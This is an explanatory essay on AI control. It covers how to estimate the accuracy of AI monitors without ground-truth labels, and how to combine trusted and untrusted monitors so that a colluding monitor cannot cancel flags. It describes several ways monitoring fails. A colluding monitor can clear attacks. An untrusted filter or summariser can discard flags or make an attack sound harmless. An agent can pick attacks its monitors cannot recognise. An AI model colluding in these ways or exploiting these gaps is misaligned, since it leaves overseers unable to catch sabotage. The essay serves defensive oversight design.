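The problem is far worse in ordinary traffic, where attacks are rare. If one action in 50,000 is an attack, and each monitor flags 60% of attacks and 1% of harmless actions, attacks contribute only about 0.000007 to c. A correlation of 0.0007 between the two monitors' false alarms would contribute just as much. No tester could rule out a correlation that small, since monitors tend to flag the same harmless actions. Latent class models are therefore unsuitable for raw logs and should be used, if at all, only on test sets that contain many attacks.

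Checking some cases by hand helps a great deal. *Evaluating Diagnostics in the Absence of a Gold Standard*, a summary by the US National Institutes of Health, describes later work by Albert and Dodd in which verifying even a small percentage of cases made the estimates insensitive to the assumed dependence. People would have to choose those cases independently of the monitors' verdicts, or verification bias would return.

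The simple model may still be worth using. *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* found in simulations that assuming independence, even wrongly, was much better than treating one imperfect test as the truth. A tester who would otherwise take the trusted monitors' verdicts as correct labels would probably do better with a latent class model. But the simulations concerned medical tests such as blood tests, which can't err on purpose as an untrusted monitor might.

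### Newer models of dependent judges

*Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) models the dependence between AI judges directly. It adapts the Ising model, which physicists use to describe how atoms in a magnet tend to line up with one another. The adapted model gives each judge a tendency to vote yes and each pair of judges a tendency to vote alike. Both tendencies can depend on the true answer, so the model can represent judges that share mistakes on one kind of item but not on another.

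They prove that a rule that assumes the judges are independent can keep failing no matter how many judges are added, even when each judge is better than chance. In their example, the judges mostly vote yes on positive items, but sometimes nearly all of them vote no. The rule treats that near-unanimous no as overwhelming evidence that the item is negative. A rule that accounts for the dependence correctly classifies the item as positive, because negative items produce more evenly divided votes.

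They also tested the approach with six judges on three tasks, fitting the models without labels. The judges decided whether a passage answered a question, whether a comment was toxic, and whether a summary was factually correct. The table gives the share of correct decisions.

| Task | Equal votes | Weighted votes, assuming independence | Same dependence for both classes | Different dependence for each class |
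|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 80% | 82% | 88% | 90% |
| Toxicity | 69% | 72% | 77% | 79% |
| Summaries | 60% | 61% | 64% | 68% |

These gains are worthwhile, and they suggest that a developer who combines trusted monitors by voting should account for dependence between them. But they don't help when all the monitors share a blind spot. The theorem's rule can detect a collective mistake only because unanimous clearance is unusual for a negative item. In monitoring, nearly every harmless trajectory gets unanimous clearance, so an attack that all the monitors miss looks like ordinary work. The proofs also apply to an ideal rule that uses the true dependence, and Balasubramanian and colleagues leave open whether the guarantee holds for the fitted version.

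Zhang and Martinez address the narrower case of one judge that gives repeated verdicts. On their data, the standard latent class model underestimated the total error rate in all 42 combinations of model, instructions and question set, and its 95% intervals for the share of wrong answers accepted never contained the true value. They then let the chance of acceptance vary from item to item, which adds only one parameter, for the correlation between repeated verdicts. With this change, the intervals for the share of wrong answers accepted contained the true value about 90% of the time on the main set of questions.

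The improved model still requires a judge that does better than chance, and preferably much better. Where J was below 0.2, the model ranked right and wrong answers no better than guessing, on average. Labelling a few items helped with the totals but not with individual cases. In three settings with J around 0.16, labels for 5% of the items cut the average error in the estimated share of right answers from 29 percentage points to 3, although the researchers chose the labelled items in a way that makes this result look better. A tester might therefore learn how common misconduct is in an attack-rich set, but not which trajectories contain it.

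Ameur and colleagues more cautiously report a range. In one of their simulations, three judges with dependent errors produced an estimated success rate of 50.2%, when the true rate was 52.5%. Allowing for the full dependence built into the simulation gave a range of 41.3% to 59.7%, which contains the true rate but is much less informative. It's impossible to tell from the verdicts alone how much dependence to allow for. As the dependence in the simulations grew, the average error of the label-free estimate rose from 0.9 to 3.4 percentage points, while an estimate that used a human audit of a random 10% of the cases stayed within 1 point. They recommend the audit as the default and the panel of judges as a supplementary check.

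A tester also can't learn much about a monitor from the consistency of its verdicts, since a monitor that cleared every attack by the model it was monitoring would be highly consistent too. Zhu computed a standard reliability score of 0.5223 for Claude Haiku 4.5, almost the same as the 0.5231 computed from answers with no judging errors. The score mostly measured how varied the test items were.

### Flags can be checked, clearances have to be believed

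When a monitor flags a trajectory, it makes a specific claim, for example that the agent deleted a security rule without permission, and a person can check the claim by looking at that action. A clearance covers the whole trajectory, so checking it requires someone to read the full record and be able to recognise an attack. A colluding monitor therefore does its damage through clearances, and a developer can limit that damage by not letting them override anyone else's judgment.

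The untrusted monitor is allowed to add flags but not to cancel a trusted monitor's flag. Suppose the trusted monitors together flag 60% of attacks, an honest untrusted monitor would independently flag 90%, and a colluding one would flag none. The combined system would then flag 96% of attacks if the untrusted monitor is honest and 60% if it is colluding.

| Rule | Untrusted monitor is honest | Untrusted monitor colludes |
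|---|---|---|
| Use only the trusted monitors | 60% | 60% |
| Untrusted monitor may only add flags | 96% | 60% |
| Untrusted monitor may cancel trusted flags | 54% | 0% |

Under the second rule, every trajectory that a trusted monitor flags goes to review whatever the untrusted monitor decides, so collusion cannot push detection below the level that trusted monitoring achieves alone. This guarantee is much easier to establish than the untrusted monitor's honesty. The developer doesn't need to know whether that monitor colludes, and can still benefit from its skill if it is honest.

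The guarantee depends on people reading the trusted flags. If the trusted monitors produce 500 flags a week and the untrusted one adds 9,500, reviewers who can read 1,000 chosen at random will see only a tenth of the trusted flags. Detection then falls from 60% to 6%. An honest but oversensitive monitor could cause this as easily as a colluding one. The developer can prevent it by setting aside enough time to review every trusted flag and using only the remaining time for the untrusted monitor's flags.

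Later filters can also break the rule without anyone noticing. In Anthropic's system, a second stage discards 95% of the flags from one monitor before people see them. If an untrusted model runs such a stage, it can cancel flags even if the first monitor can't. Letting an untrusted model sort the queue by urgency raises the same problem, because reviewers may never reach the bottom. If false alarms from the trusted monitors make some filtering unavoidable, it is safer to use fixed rules or another trusted model, and to have people read a random sample of the discarded flags. An untrusted model that summarises a flagged trajectory could also make an attack sound harmless, so reviewers should be able to see the trusted monitor's reasons and the original record.

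Human reviewers also miss attacks. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), individual human audits missed 74% of the sabotage they encountered. Those auditors had to find the sabotage themselves, and a flag that points to the right passage should make this easier. But human review may still miss attacks that even an expert would struggle to recognise.

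The developer also needs to know the trusted monitor's detection rate. Synthetic attacks are useful for measuring it, because a trusted monitor has no hidden reason to treat a staged attack differently from a real one. But the staged attacks may not be realistic. An agent that knows which models are monitoring it may choose attacks they can't understand, so a trusted monitor that flags 60% of staged attacks might flag far fewer of those the agent would actually attempt. The guarantee would still hold, but it would ensure only a much lower detection rate.
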